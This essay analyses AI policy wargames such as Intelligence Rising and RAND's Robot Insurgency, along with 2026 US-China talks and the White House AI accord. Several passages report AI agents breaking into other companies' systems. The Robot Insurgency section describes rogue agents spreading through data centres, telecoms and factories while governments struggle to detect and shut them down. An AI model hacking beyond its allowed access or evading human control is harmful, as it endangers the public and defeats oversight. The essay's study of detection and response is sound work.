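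Delays in the game also differ in length from real ones. A team that waits one turn gives its rivals two years to overtake it, and the game has no obvious way to represent a two-week pause. If facilitators offered a delay of a few months, with a known effect on the safety roll, some teams might accept it.

OpenAI's pauses also followed actual incidents. Its agents had attacked another company, and its managers could see what had gone wrong. A team in Intelligence Rising has to decide before a dice roll shows whether its system is dangerous, and hoping for a good roll is easier than ignoring an attack that has already happened.

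In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that under the new policy, the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. A company team in Intelligence Rising with a rival one turn behind could follow that policy and still deploy.

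## International agreements come late and are often broken

Players in Intelligence Rising usually form blocs by country before anyone proposes a treaty. The Chinese government and the Chinese company begin as separate teams and nobody tells them to cooperate, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that the two teams spend most turns around the same table, planning actions together. The US government's players spend the early turns trying to persuade the American companies to join them. By the middle of the game, teams within a bloc have often set up a joint organisation, such as an American industry body for AI safety.

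Talks between the two blocs tend to start only in the endgame, when someone is close to radically transformative AI. Sometimes a theft prompts them by suddenly allowing the bloc that was behind to deploy too. Negotiators have little time by then and usually fail to find terms that both states can accept. When they do sign a hurried agreement, one side often breaks it, and the game ends in cyberattacks or military conflict.

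Agreements to slow the development of radically transformative AI, or to develop it jointly, occurred in only a few of the 43 games. In those games, at least one party usually cheated, and the cheater was a team with plenty of research capacity. Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't say how many games they mean by "few", so "usually" could mean three agreements out of four. Their recollection that agreements were rare is firmer than their recollection of how often parties cheated, because it draws on all 43 games.

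### Why talks start late

The limit on policy actions probably delays diplomacy. Offering a treaty uses one of a team's two actions for the turn, so a busy government may leave it for later. Voters also give the government little reason to hurry, since AI becomes the deciding issue in US presidential elections in only a few games, and only near the end.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues also find that most players are barely aware of how much their early choices limit their later ones. For example, a government that helps its companies race in the second turn gives its rival a reason to distrust the treaty it offers in the sixth.

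The short sessions also make agreements harder to reach. Playing five to seven turns in about four hours leaves less than 50 minutes per turn, including the time the facilitator needs to resolve everyone's actions. Each turn represents two years, in which real diplomats could consult experts, exchange drafts and test inspection methods. Some of the talks may therefore have failed only because players had too little time to work out an arms control treaty.

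Players have less time to negotiate than real diplomats, but they also have less work to do. A state team usually has two or three members, who can settle their position in a few minutes. A real president first has to resolve disputes between departments and may then need the legislature's support. Nobody has measured which difference matters more.

### The defection check

After the United States and China agree to a treaty, usually with the companies' support, the facilitator can run an optional defection check. The facilitator secretly asks each party whether it will comply or cheat, and indicates how easy cheating would be. How easy it is depends on how much effort the parties have put into verifying that everyone is complying.

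Suppose the two states agree to stop training AI systems above a certain size. The facilitator will tell them that cheating would be hard if they have used actions over three turns to track chips and place inspectors in each other's data centres, but easy if they drafted the treaty in the last turn and left inspections for later. Gruetzemacher and colleagues give no scale for this, so the facilitator has to judge how much harder a given set of inspections makes cheating.

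A treaty will often be broken even when each party is fairly reliable. If four parties each comply with probability 0.7, independently of one another, at least one will cheat in 76% of cases.

The parties to a freeze are probably not equally tempted to break it. A company in the lead might need only one more secret project to win, while a company that is far behind gains little from cheating because it could not reach the top level in time. This would explain why the teams that cheat tend to be strong in research, and it suggests that a treaty depends mostly on the one or two parties closest to the goal.

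The check itself may encourage cheating. The person running the game privately gives players a choice between keeping the treaty and breaking it, even if they had never considered breaking it. Players can then cheat without the embarrassment of proposing it to colleagues, and on the last turn nobody can punish them afterward. Some may also cheat to make the ending more exciting.

Real governments are also tempted to break treaties. They can do so in secret, and when a government fears its rival, some of its officials will suggest cheating. A facilitator who never raised that option would make treaties look safer than they are.

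Players also cheat without being prompted. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that in most games, teams secretly use underhanded methods while publicly criticising others for unethical behaviour. In one of their examples, Microsoft signs a treaty not to advance the most capable AI until all the safety research is complete, then secretly continues to advance it. A team can do this with the secret actions available on every turn.

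The defection check therefore didn't create the cheating, though it may have made it more common. Organisers could test this by running some games where nobody mentions cheating and a team that wants to cheat has to use one of its two policy actions to do so. If far fewer teams then broke their treaties, the facilitator's question would explain much of the pattern.

### Why states do not trust the agreements

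A state that is behind in the AI race often fears that the winner will dominate it permanently, and this fear drives many runners-up to attack. In Intelligence Rising, an AI system from China spreads Chinese values and one from the United States spreads Western values, so a treaty that covers only safety does not remove the fear.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that if only one system is likely to become dominant, success depends on an agreement that guarantees the autonomy of both democratic and non-democratic governments. An example with invented numbers shows why such a guarantee could prevent an attack and why it has to be believable.

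Suppose a state that is behind values its independence at 100 points. It would lose 20 points by attacking the leader, and the attack would have a 70% chance of preventing deployment. Its expected loss from attacking is therefore 20 points plus 30% of 100, or 50 points. If it waits with no guarantee, and is certain the leader will dominate it, it loses 100 points, so it attacks. With a guarantee, waiting is better only if the state thinks the leader is more likely than not to keep its word.

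Secrecy makes such confidence difficult. The facilitators noticed that building up military strength could be less destabilising than building up cyber power. They suggest this may be because states have to build military forces in public but can often develop cyber power in secret. Teams can hide AI research in the same way, so even an honest government struggles to prove that it has stopped. Rigorous audits of the leading laboratories would help, but players rarely make them a priority.

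A treaty between governments also has to control companies. In the game, American companies act without their government's knowledge much more often than Chinese companies do. The US President could sign a freeze in good faith while a company in California kept working, and China would have no reason to treat that differently from a violation by the US government.

### US elections

A dice roll decides the US presidential election every second turn, or every four game years. The facilitator considers circumstances such as the economy, unrest over unemployment and foreign interference. As an election approaches, the US team may use its actions solely to keep its party in power.

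When a Republican president replaces a Democratic one, the US team often abandons its earlier strategy, and other states can no longer rely on the agreements they made with it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say these changes tend to end badly for the world. A game of five to seven turns has two or three elections, so a treaty that takes three turns to build has to survive at least one election.

This finding depends a lot on the players. The facilitators observed that even US citizens struggle to switch quickly from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other. A player might spend an hour negotiating a treaty as one president and then have to play the opponent who defeated that president. Tearing up the treaty is an easy way to show that the president has changed. The size of the effect also varied with how players portrayed the new president, and most players were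 Europeans and North Americans from groups interested in AI risk, who may share a view of how Republicans behave.

Facilitators describe the Chinese team as more consistent and predictable than the US team, but the rules put only the US team through elections, which regularly disrupt it. The game therefore can't provide much evidence that China's real political system makes its policy steadier, although that may well be true.

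### What successful agreements had in common

In a handful of games, players coordinated well enough to make the facilitators more hopeful. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, the best chances come when players recognise the size of the problem early, build trust over years, and eventually sign treaties with rigorous verification that covers both states and companies. They add that guarantees of each state's autonomy and values are often necessary.

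An early start matters because the other conditions take time. If two governments begin sharing safety research in the second turn, each can see whether the other keeps a small promise before having to rely on a large one. They also have several turns to build inspections that make cheating difficult. A government that waits until the sixth turn has to ask its rival to trust a large promise without a record of smaller ones kept or inspections already in place.

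The guarantee of autonomy is the hardest condition to meet. Gruetzemacher and colleagues imagine that China promises to let Western states develop their own radically transformative AI if China gets there first. China would need a reason to keep that promise once it had the system. The two sides might build technical limits into the AI, but each would have to help design the limits and check that the other had installed them. States have never cooperated so closely on their most sensitive national security technology.

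The terms would be hard to agree on even if both sides were sincere. Russia is trying to annex territory, China claims Taiwan, and the conflict between North and South Korea remains unsettled, so a promise to respect every state's autonomy would require some governments to give up current ambitions. It is also unclear how much autonomy would be enough. If China refused to let Western states build their own systems, those states might have to use Chinese systems that applied Chinese censorship rules.

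The three facilitators live in Britain and the United States and describe themselves as strongly committed to Western values. After years of running the game, they became more willing to accept a Chinese victory. They would much rather see Western states lose the race but keep their autonomy than see a global catastrophe.

Few games went well, and the favourable conditions tended to occur together, so the games can't show which condition made the difference. Players who already trusted each other may have been both more willing to set up inspections and less inclined to cheat. The facilitator also makes cheating harder when the parties have invested in verification, so part of verification's benefit is built into the rules. That rule is reasonable, but a good result under it doesn't confirm that inspections of real data centres would work.

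RAND's game Tsunami could provide a comparison with Intelligence Rising. *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes how RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of Artificial General Intelligence created the game to explore how developing and deploying AGI would affect geopolitics. It simulates the decisions of national leaders who have to bring AGI into their societies while coping with economic, military and cultural problems. Its subject is wider than the race in Intelligence Rising, so a leader might want an agreement abroad to gain time for a crisis at home. If leaders in Tsunami also negotiated late and broke their promises, the technology tree and win conditions of Intelligence Rising would be less likely to explain this pattern.

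### The US-China talks of 2026

In September 2026, the United States and China held their first dialogue on AI under their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington and agreed to continue it. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes almost identical statements from both governments. They promise a communication channel for AI incidents and an exchange of views on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next meeting due by November. The main difference is that the White House writes "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers, where China writes "AI".

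The channel is meant to stop an accident from becoming a larger crisis. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche gives the example of AI agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. He says it is currently unclear how either government would convince the other that this was not a deliberate attack. The example was plausible, because OpenAI's agents had already broken into other organisations' systems that year.

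Much of the channel still had to be designed. The White House gave no opening date, and InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report, says it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what information each side would share. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other, and they would probably need technical staff to handle the messages.

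Before the November talks, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, in Shenzhen, China. They promised more cooperation on AI, according to the Chinese account reported in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, but announced no major breakthrough.

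The most specific result came from Bessent, who said the next day that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). No written statement from the meeting included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's foreign ministry said only that the two countries should keep AI under human control, and mentioned no specific limits on military systems.

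The next official dialogue was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by Taiwan's 聯合新聞網. As of early December, neither government appears to have confirmed that the meeting took place or announced any results. The known results of the November diplomacy are therefore a general promise to cooperate and an unwritten understanding about military AI.

These talks have so far produced little that either side could break, so they don't yet test whether governments break AI agreements. Neither country has promised to slow its AI research or share the results. The military understanding sets a limit, but TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the governments have not explained how anyone would monitor it. They also haven't decided what counts as a major military action or as enough human involvement. In Intelligence Rising, the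 facilitator would have to tell both states that cheating on a treaty like this was very easy.

In most games, the blocs start negotiating seriously when one of them is about to win. The real governments started talks in a different position. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks China was behind at the time but close enough to believe it could catch up. He thinks this rivalry complicates any cooperation, and that September's modest results may be close to the most the relationship allows. But he also thinks dialogue could build confidence, which is how the successful games began.

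Progress has been slow even on less ambitious agreements. American and Chinese defence officials held two days of talks on crisis communication in early November, but did not finish a memorandum on preventing military accidents. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) attributes the delay to differing views within the US administration. Differing views would rarely delay a state team of two or three players, so the games may underestimate how early real governments need to start negotiating.

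Competition also continued during the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent through data centres abroad. Bessent said the rivalry would not affect the agreement on military AI. That may be right for an agreement that puts neither side at a competitive disadvantage, but a promise to stop training larger models would be much harder to separate from the dispute over chips.

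American officials have offered China some reassurance that the United States does not seek to dominate it, but only in speeches. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's senior policy official, said in early December that the United States was not pursuing regime change or the "strangulation of China". He also insisted on a balance of power in Asia that favours the United States. Such statements fall far short of the guarantees of autonomy that Gruetzemacher and colleagues have in mind, which would bind both countries after one of them had won.

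The relationship depends heavily on the two presidents. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things". He had about two years left in office, the length of one turn in Intelligence Rising. A successor could easily drop arrangements that rest on personal goodwill and unwritten promises, as happens after many elections in the game.

The principle behind the military understanding, by contrast, survived a change of party in the White House. In November 2024, President Joe Biden, a Democrat, agreed with Xi that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Two years later, by Bessent's account, a Republican president endorsed the same principle for a wider range of military operations. The commitment may have lasted because keeping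 it required neither country to give up an advantage.

Agreements about shared dangers may survive for the same reason. Neither Washington nor Beijing would benefit from mistaking an accident for an attack, and the cooperation that Root considers possible would also limit the spread of dangerous technology. But under an agreement to slow down, the leading country would have to give up much more. The Straits Times quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, as saying that an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

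## Governments take over AI companies, partner with them or defer to them

A government that wants to control advanced AI, whether to keep a treaty or to win a race, has to settle its relationship with the companies that build it. Accounts of the games often don't clearly distinguish three possible outcomes. In nationalisation, the state takes ownership or full control of a company. In a public-private partnership, the state and a company develop AI together, but the company remains a separate organisation. A government can also defer to a company, leaving the main decisions to its managers even while funding the company or buying its products.

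The difference matters most when deciding whether to deploy a system. Suppose a company has finished training a powerful AI, its managers want to release it now, and the President's advisers want six more months of tests. If the state has nationalised the company, the President can order the tests. In a partnership, what happens depends on what the two sides agreed beforehand. If the government has deferred to the company, the President can only ask it to run the tests.

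Security is one argument for strong government control. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND finding that companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing their models without government help. It also cites a 2024 report by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress and wanted the United States to pursue AGI through a programme like the Manhattan Project. But a government can help with security without taking ownership. In Intelligence Rising, American partnerships often end up with the government guarding a company's data centres and the managers controlling deployment.

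### Reactive policy and late takeovers

State teams in Intelligence Rising usually pursue national advantage or deal with problems that recent AI products have caused. Gruetzemacher and colleagues find that the teams seldom act on future problems. Even when they do, their policies are often too modest because AI advances faster than the players expected.

The rules contribute to this, since the designers intended companies to get ahead of passive governments. Each turn represents two years, so if a government waits to see what a company releases, the company may be releasing something more powerful by the time the government can respond.

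Players on state teams often struggle to think of effective regulations, which makes the problem worse. The facilitators take this as a reason for real governments to consult outside experts early. The players may also struggle because it is hard to invent a new kind of law in a few minutes.

The US team may set up a partnership with companies to develop AI in the middle of the game, but governments often wait until the endgame approaches before trying to nationalise companies or draw them into partnerships. China might nationalise Tencent, for example, while the United States takes a majority stake in Microsoft's AI division. In one example from the study, a late takeover of Baidu gives China enough cyber power for a decisive advantage.

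### Chinese and American companies

A formal takeover changes less in China, because the players running the Chinese company usually plan their actions with the government from the start. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe Chinese companies as to some degree implicitly nationalised throughout the game. The researchers think this closeness helps China develop safe AI, since the state can direct a company's research towards safety without bargaining.

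American companies usually side with their government too, but they often want something in return, such as favourable regulation. In quite a few games, they agreed to develop autonomous weapons in exchange for government resources. Requests for weapons work caused arguments within company teams, which sometimes refused and sometimes did the research in secret. The companies have a strong bargaining position because their research capacity and available cash can match or exceed what the government can devote to AI.

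When the United States does form a partnership, the government often defers to the companies on the most important decision of the game, whether to deploy radically transformative AI. The government contributes military force to protect the companies if necessary.

Players very rarely use the Defense Production Act, a US law that, according to the study, effectively lets federal agencies take control of companies critical to national security. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that companies avoid being taken over because they have gained so much soft and economic power by the later turns.

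In these wargames, if neither government gets much involved, Western companies are more likely to develop radically transformative AI before their Chinese rivals. But the Western companies often fail to deal with safety, and China sometimes responds with violence. A US team that wants to win quickly therefore has a reason to leave its companies alone, though this may make the ending more dangerous.

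Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that nationalisation, especially alongside international agreements, is the best way to coordinate everyone involved. However, that combination was rare. The conclusion also supports state ownership less strongly than it first appears to, because of how the study uses the word "nationalisation".

### How often each outcome occurs

Gruetzemacher and colleagues explain in a footnote that "nationalisation" can mean either a complete takeover or a public-private partnership. Elsewhere they write "complete nationalisation" when they mean only a takeover. Their claims about how often nationalisation happens therefore include partnerships in some places but not in others.

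| What happens in Intelligence Rising | How often | What the claim counts |
|---|---|---|
| States compete through companies by funding them, buying their services or forming partnerships | Most games | Partnerships and looser support |
| The two states race directly, which often requires nationalisation | A large minority of games | Direct races, some with takeovers or partnerships |
| Governments try to gain control of companies or partner with them towards the endgame | "Often" | Attempted takeovers and partnerships |
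| The United States completely nationalises a company | Less often than China | Takeovers only |
| The United States invokes the Defense Production Act | Very rarely | Uses of one law |

The "large minority" is therefore not a count of takeovers. Suppose the two states raced directly in 15 of the 43 games, with governments forming partnerships in ten of them and taking over companies in the other five. A reader who took "nationalisation" literally would count 15 takeovers instead of five. The study gives no separate number for complete takeovers by either country, so it supports the claim that China takes over companies more often than the United States does, but not an estimate of how often either does so.

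### The nationalisation checks

The game's rules produce part of the contrast between the US and China. When a US team tries to nationalise a company, the facilitator may require the team to pass an extra check. This can be a test of the country's internal stability, which represents opposition in Congress, or a contest between the government's soft power and the company's, which represents a legal challenge. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe no equivalent check for China, where the game treats complete nationalisation as acceptable.

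Suppose, using invented numbers, that each government tries to nationalise a company in 20 games, and the check gives the US team a 50% chance of success. China would succeed 20 times and the United States about 10 times, even though both sets of players wanted the same thing. The check may also discourage attempts, because a failed one uses up one of the team's two policy actions for the turn. A US player who expects to fail may propose a partnership instead, and the record will not show that the player would have preferred a takeover.

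Delay also weakens a government's position in the soft power contest, because companies tend to gain influence as the game goes on. A government that waits until the endgame to attempt a takeover does so when the company is best able to resist. Slow policymaking may therefore be one reason takeovers by the US government are rare.

Real American presidents face similar obstacles. In 1952, Harry Truman ordered his government to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues expect nationalising an AI company to be harder in the United States than in China, and think it might require the Defense Production Act or a new law. They advise governments to prepare the option early, with safeguards and attention to the companies' concerns, so that they don't have to improvise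 a takeover in a crisis.

Realistic checks make the American outcomes more believable. But the designers believed an American takeover would be difficult and made it difficult in the game, so its rarity there can't confirm that they were right.

The lack of a check for China is harder to justify. A takeover might drive away researchers or foreign customers, or put officials in charge of work they don't understand. Losing researchers would be especially damaging because the facilitators think American companies already have an advantage in talent. Many players were less comfortable in Chinese roles, so few were well placed to object that the game made nationalisation too easy for China.

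Organisers could test the effect of the checks by running some games with the same check for both countries and others with no check for either. If US players still preferred partnerships when there was no check on a takeover, the checks would not be the main reason for that preference.

The checks don't explain as well why companies keep the final say within partnerships. The study describes no rule that gives companies the final say, and the terms depend on what players propose and how the facilitator resolves those proposals. The checks may still have helped companies indirectly, since a company can hold out for better terms if it knows the government will struggle to seize it.

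### Companies as powerful as governments

Players often resisted the idea that a single company could become rich enough to "capture the future" by gaining a strategic advantage over everyone else. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that the players may have judged correctly that markets make such dominance unlikely, or that they may have struggled to imagine a world so different from their own. The facilitators point out that such dominance has a precedent in the East India Company, a British trading company that dominated much of India in the 18th century.

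If the players lacked imagination, this might also help explain why state teams act late. A team has little reason to prepare for a company that could defy the government if none of its players believe one could exist. The study doesn't test this, and players could equally have delayed because they were busy with something else.

In RAND's 26 games about economic and social disruption, players took the danger of corporate control over AI more seriously. Shenk, Girven and colleagues report that players repeatedly worried about a small number of companies controlling the most powerful AI. Players feared these companies could resist oversight, gain control of political processes and concentrate enough wealth to destabilise democracy.

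The two sets of players did not necessarily disagree. RAND's players worried about a few companies rather than a single winner, and people can fear an outcome without thinking it likely. They played in 2025 and 2026, after the last Intelligence Rising game in the study. Their scenarios were about economic disruption, which directed their attention to wealth and power. The group included former officials, business and civil society leaders, and researchers from the United States, Europe and Asia, so it was broader than one made up only of AI specialists.

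In nearly every game, RAND's players also warned that AGI could replace whole categories of workers faster than retraining or unemployment programmes could respond. The players thought this could weaken governments financially, because income tax would bring in less money just as more people needed help.

Suppose a company pays a worker $100,000 a year, and the worker pays $25,000 of that in tax. The company then replaces the worker with an AI system that costs $20,000 a year, which increases its profit by $80,000. If the government taxes that profit at 20%, it collects $16,000, which is $9,000 less than before, and it may also have to support the worker. If the company moves the profit to a country that doesn't tax it, the government collects nothing. This is why Shenk, Girven and colleagues recommend that governments coordinate their taxes on AI.

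They also recommend that governments monitor the labour market in real time and authorise emergency spending in advance. For example, a legislature could decide that payments will begin once a certain share of workers in an occupation lose their jobs. The government would still be reacting to harm, but the law would already be in place. Other proposals include trials of shorter working weeks and a universal basic income.

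Shenk, Girven and colleagues recommend that governments build their own capacity to test the most advanced AI systems, so that they don't have to rely on what AI companies report. They also want governments to write playbooks for managing relations with dominant companies, covering steps from information sharing to emergency intervention. A government could then start by asking a company for information and step in if the danger grew, rather than choosing once between deference and control. It would need to decide in advance what would justify stepping in.

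Since every RAND report lists missing capabilities and playbooks, what the players asked for is more informative than the fact that they asked. But the games had no company team to refuse an inspection or challenge an intervention in court, so they can't show how well a government's playbook would work against a company that resists it.

### The company that asked for help

In RAND's Two Moonshots game, players had to respond to an American company that claimed to have reached AGI and asked for government support. Predd and colleagues report that players wanted a framework for working with AI companies that would create opportunities for closer collaboration as the technology became more powerful.

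The players' main proposals, such as investment and access to government data, did not require taking over the company. The report's key takeaways do not include centralising AI development under government control, which indicates that it was not a main theme of the six runs, though individual players may have suggested it.

However, the scenario encouraged partnership, because the company asked for help and so had already accepted some government involvement. Players did not have to decide whether to seize a firm that refused to cooperate. If RAND ran a version in which the company announced AGI and told the government to stay out, more players might recommend a takeover.

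Even when the company was willing to work with the government, players had to judge whether its claim was true. The government could give away money and classified data for nothing if the claim was false, but China might catch up if it was true and the government waited for proof. Players therefore wanted officials to have the expertise to understand advanced AI developments in the United States and abroad. According to Girven, credible technical verification and frameworks for dealing with AI companies were common themes across the six runs.

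Players in the economic games reached much the same conclusion about testing while working on a different crisis. This modestly supports treating the lack of government testing as a real gap. It is stronger evidence than agreement between several runs of one scenario, but the same organisation designed and summarised both sets of games.

### The White House accord of 2026

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. According to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*, the accord calls for outside reviews, risk assessments and internal checks on the companies' models. Signing was voluntary, and the accord appears to have no legal force. Trump presented it as the industry regulating itself.

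The agreement was a reaction to reports from OpenAI and Anthropic that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems, and the signatories promised to work to prevent their tools from doing so, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. But it came less than three months after the attack on Hugging Face, much faster than Intelligence Rising's two-year turns allow. The game may therefore exaggerate how slowly governments react, though a voluntary accord is much quicker to produce than a law.

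On 4 October, Trump announced a federal task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The group is supposed to keep the United States ahead in AI and coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers and other groups. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff. El Cronista notes that the announcement did not specify what authority the group would have, and nothing released at the time gave it a role in enforcing the accord. Clayton said the group would examine existing law and consider what Congress could do. He pointed to finance, where regulators worked out risk models with the industry.

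The Justice Department then announced its own task force on 5 November. According to *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), by the law firm Bracewell, the task force will coordinate criminal and civil AI cases and act as the department's main contact with Clayton's group. Its targets include foreign states, criminal organisations and companies that break the law. It will also advise on proposals that support innovation "without burdensome regulation". The government can therefore prosecute an AI company for illegal conduct, but the task force gives it no role in deciding what the company develops.

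Officials met the signatories on 3 December and agreed on dates for carrying out the accord, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December to monitor the safety of their models. They committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and each will aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review its compliance.

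Of the three outcomes, these arrangements most resemble deference. The state has not taken ownership of any company, and the accord does not commit it to developing AI jointly with one. The regular meetings and agreed dates could lead to a partnership, but the companies hire the auditors, write the standards and review their own compliance. RAND's players wanted the government to be able to test advanced systems itself. The terms announced so far would not let an auditor or Clayton's group stop a company from releasing a new model that the auditor had found unsafe.

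The companies' power does not fully explain this deference. Some industry leaders had asked for federal regulation in the weeks before the task force was announced, but Trump ruled it out. In Intelligence Rising, by contrast, the nationalisation checks represent a government that wants more control but must overcome Congress or a company's lawyers to get it.

The Washington Examiner opinion article *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* describes a forecasting exercise in which a new Manhattan Project was judged infeasible because of the administration's view of the government's role in the economy. The article argues instead for a partnership like Operation Warp Speed, through which the US government and private companies sped up the development of Covid-19 vaccines.

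The President has not attempted a takeover, so the events of 2026 don't show whether Congress or the courts would prevent one. A later president who wanted to nationalise an AI company would still have to deal with both.

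## Players learn late that an AI system is out of control

In a crisis, a government can use its powers over an AI company only if it knows that the company's system is the cause. In RAND's Robot Insurgency game, players learn this when it may be too late to act. Such a delay can arise because people are slow to notice harm, or because they notice it immediately but need time to attribute it to an AI and more time to find out whose AI it is. It can also arise because developers do not recognise that a system is misaligned until they have deployed it.

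Each delay needs its own remedy. If an AI agent quietly copies a ministry's files for two months, the ministry needs better monitoring. If every traffic light in a city fails on the same morning, everyone notices, and the city needs investigators who can trace the cause. A developer about to release a system needs tests that reliably show how it will behave afterwards, and nobody yet knows how to build them.

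### The unknown attacker in Robot Insurgency

The first briefing in Robot Insurgency reported deaths in Los Angeles and similar attacks around the world, so players knew about the harm from the start but didn't know who was responsible. According to Smith and colleagues, players had to decide how to respond with several suspects and no proof, what to do about the attack itself, and how to prevent another. Their options included shutting down digital systems to contain AI agents and taking military action against states that seemed to be involved.

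The 50 players differed considerably from run to run. In the first run, 10 of the 14 players were senior analysts from RAND or elsewhere. In the third, nine of the 12 were junior analysts. In the fourth, all 11 were current or former government officials, three of whom had held top posts.

Every group debated who was most likely to have carried out the attack, and the answer determined what players wanted to do. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted an assertive response that would also stop China from moving elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If the attacker was a rogue AI agent, they thought the United States would have to cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks and stop the agent from spreading.

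A government can't easily do all of these at once. It would struggle to mobilise forces against China while asking Chinese officials to help it shut down networks. Guessing wrong could also make the crisis worse. If the President sends warships towards Taiwan and the attacker turns out to be an AI, he will have antagonised the country whose help he most needs and given the AI several more days to spread.

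Players in all four runs therefore suggested that the government invest in ways to analyse and attribute AI-enabled cyberattacks quickly. They wanted to know whether an AI was involved, who owned it or where it came from, and whether the attack was an accident. An American company's faulty agent might do the same damage as a foreign army's weapon but would call for very different conversations with other governments.

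The players also looked for "no-regret" actions, which would be worth taking whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and military command systems, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles.

An example with invented numbers shows why such actions are valuable. Suppose rogue agents have compromised 100 data centres and the number doubles every day. If the government waits a week for proof, the number will reach 12,800. If it isolates suspicious data centres immediately, and this slows the doubling to once every two days, the number will be about 1,100 after a week. If the attackers turn out to be terrorists, the government will have caused some unnecessary disruption but will not have provoked anyone.

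"No-regret" measures could still do harm. Isolating a data centre, for example, could cut off a hospital's records or a bank's payments, and the players said they couldn't estimate the wider social and economic effects of the emergency measures they wanted.

Players in every run also worried about further attacks. They said that not knowing whether to expect more would push them towards stronger, more preventive action, even if it was disruptive. In a real crisis, this could lead a government to act against its main suspect before it had good evidence.

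### After the news

Players learn in the second turn that AI agents are responsible, and by then the agents have begun taking over factories. Many players thought the agents had spread so far that an effective response might be nearly impossible.

All four groups wanted to attack the AI, but none was sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. Players in one run pointed out that the agents had probably compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so the government couldn't trust its usual ways of reaching companies and allies. That would make it hard to coordinate a worldwide shutdown by telephone and email, because the AI might read, alter or block the messages.

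The groups had similar trouble shutting down vulnerable machines. They wanted to switch off only the riskiest, such as infected drones or water pumps, but didn't know which those were. Lacking a more specific list, they started from the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. Even with a precise list, the government would need the cooperation of the companies that make and run the machines, some of them abroad. A compromised machine might also fail to respond to a shutdown command, so some players suggested building physical switches into the hardware. In two runs, players raised security and civil rights concerns about companies putting such switches in large numbers of products.

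Players in all four runs also said they would need backups for essential services and help from other countries, including China. They wanted the United States and China to have a private channel for discussing rogue AI in place before a crisis, since it would be difficult to create one in a few days. They made this request more than a year before Trump and Xi promised their channel for AI incidents.

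In the two runs where players discussed the public, they couldn't agree on what to ask of it. Some thought civilians might help by destroying dangerous machines. Others replied that people could destroy systems the country needed for its recovery.

Most of these problems would have remained even if the players had known the cause from the start. A government that identified the AI on the first morning would still have lacked a list of vulnerable machines, a way to switch them off and a means of attacking the agents. But it would have had another week to work on these, and the agents would have spread less. The four runs can't show how much the extra week would have helped, because no group learned the cause early.

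### How much the scripts decide

RAND's researchers withheld the cause until the second turn, so no group could have found out sooner, however skilled, and the week's delay is not evidence of how long attribution would really take. The researchers also decided how far the agents had spread by the time players learned of them. Players' view that an effective response is nearly impossible is a sensible judgment of the situation RAND wrote, and a milder second briefing might have left them more hopeful.

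While the cause was still unknown, the players discussed a rogue AI as one possible suspect, alongside China and terrorists. Smith and colleagues don't count how many players favoured each suspect, so we can't tell from their report whether most players blamed China and had to change their minds. The report's label for the issue, "Who, Exactly, Did This? Was There Any PRC Involvement?", suggests that China featured heavily, but RAND's analysts chose that label after the games.

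Players who accept an invitation to an exercise about AGI have a good reason to suspect an AI. An official responding to a real cyberattack would not have that hint. The game may therefore make people look quicker to suspect an AI than they would be in a real crisis, as well as slower to confirm it.

Intelligence Rising, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues run, gives players even less to detect, because the safety roll comes only when a team deploys its system. A team that neglects safety research and then rolls badly has taken a foolish risk, but it had no warning signs to miss. A game could show whether players miss signs of misalignment only if it included some, such as a test result that doesn't quite fit or an employee's worried memo.

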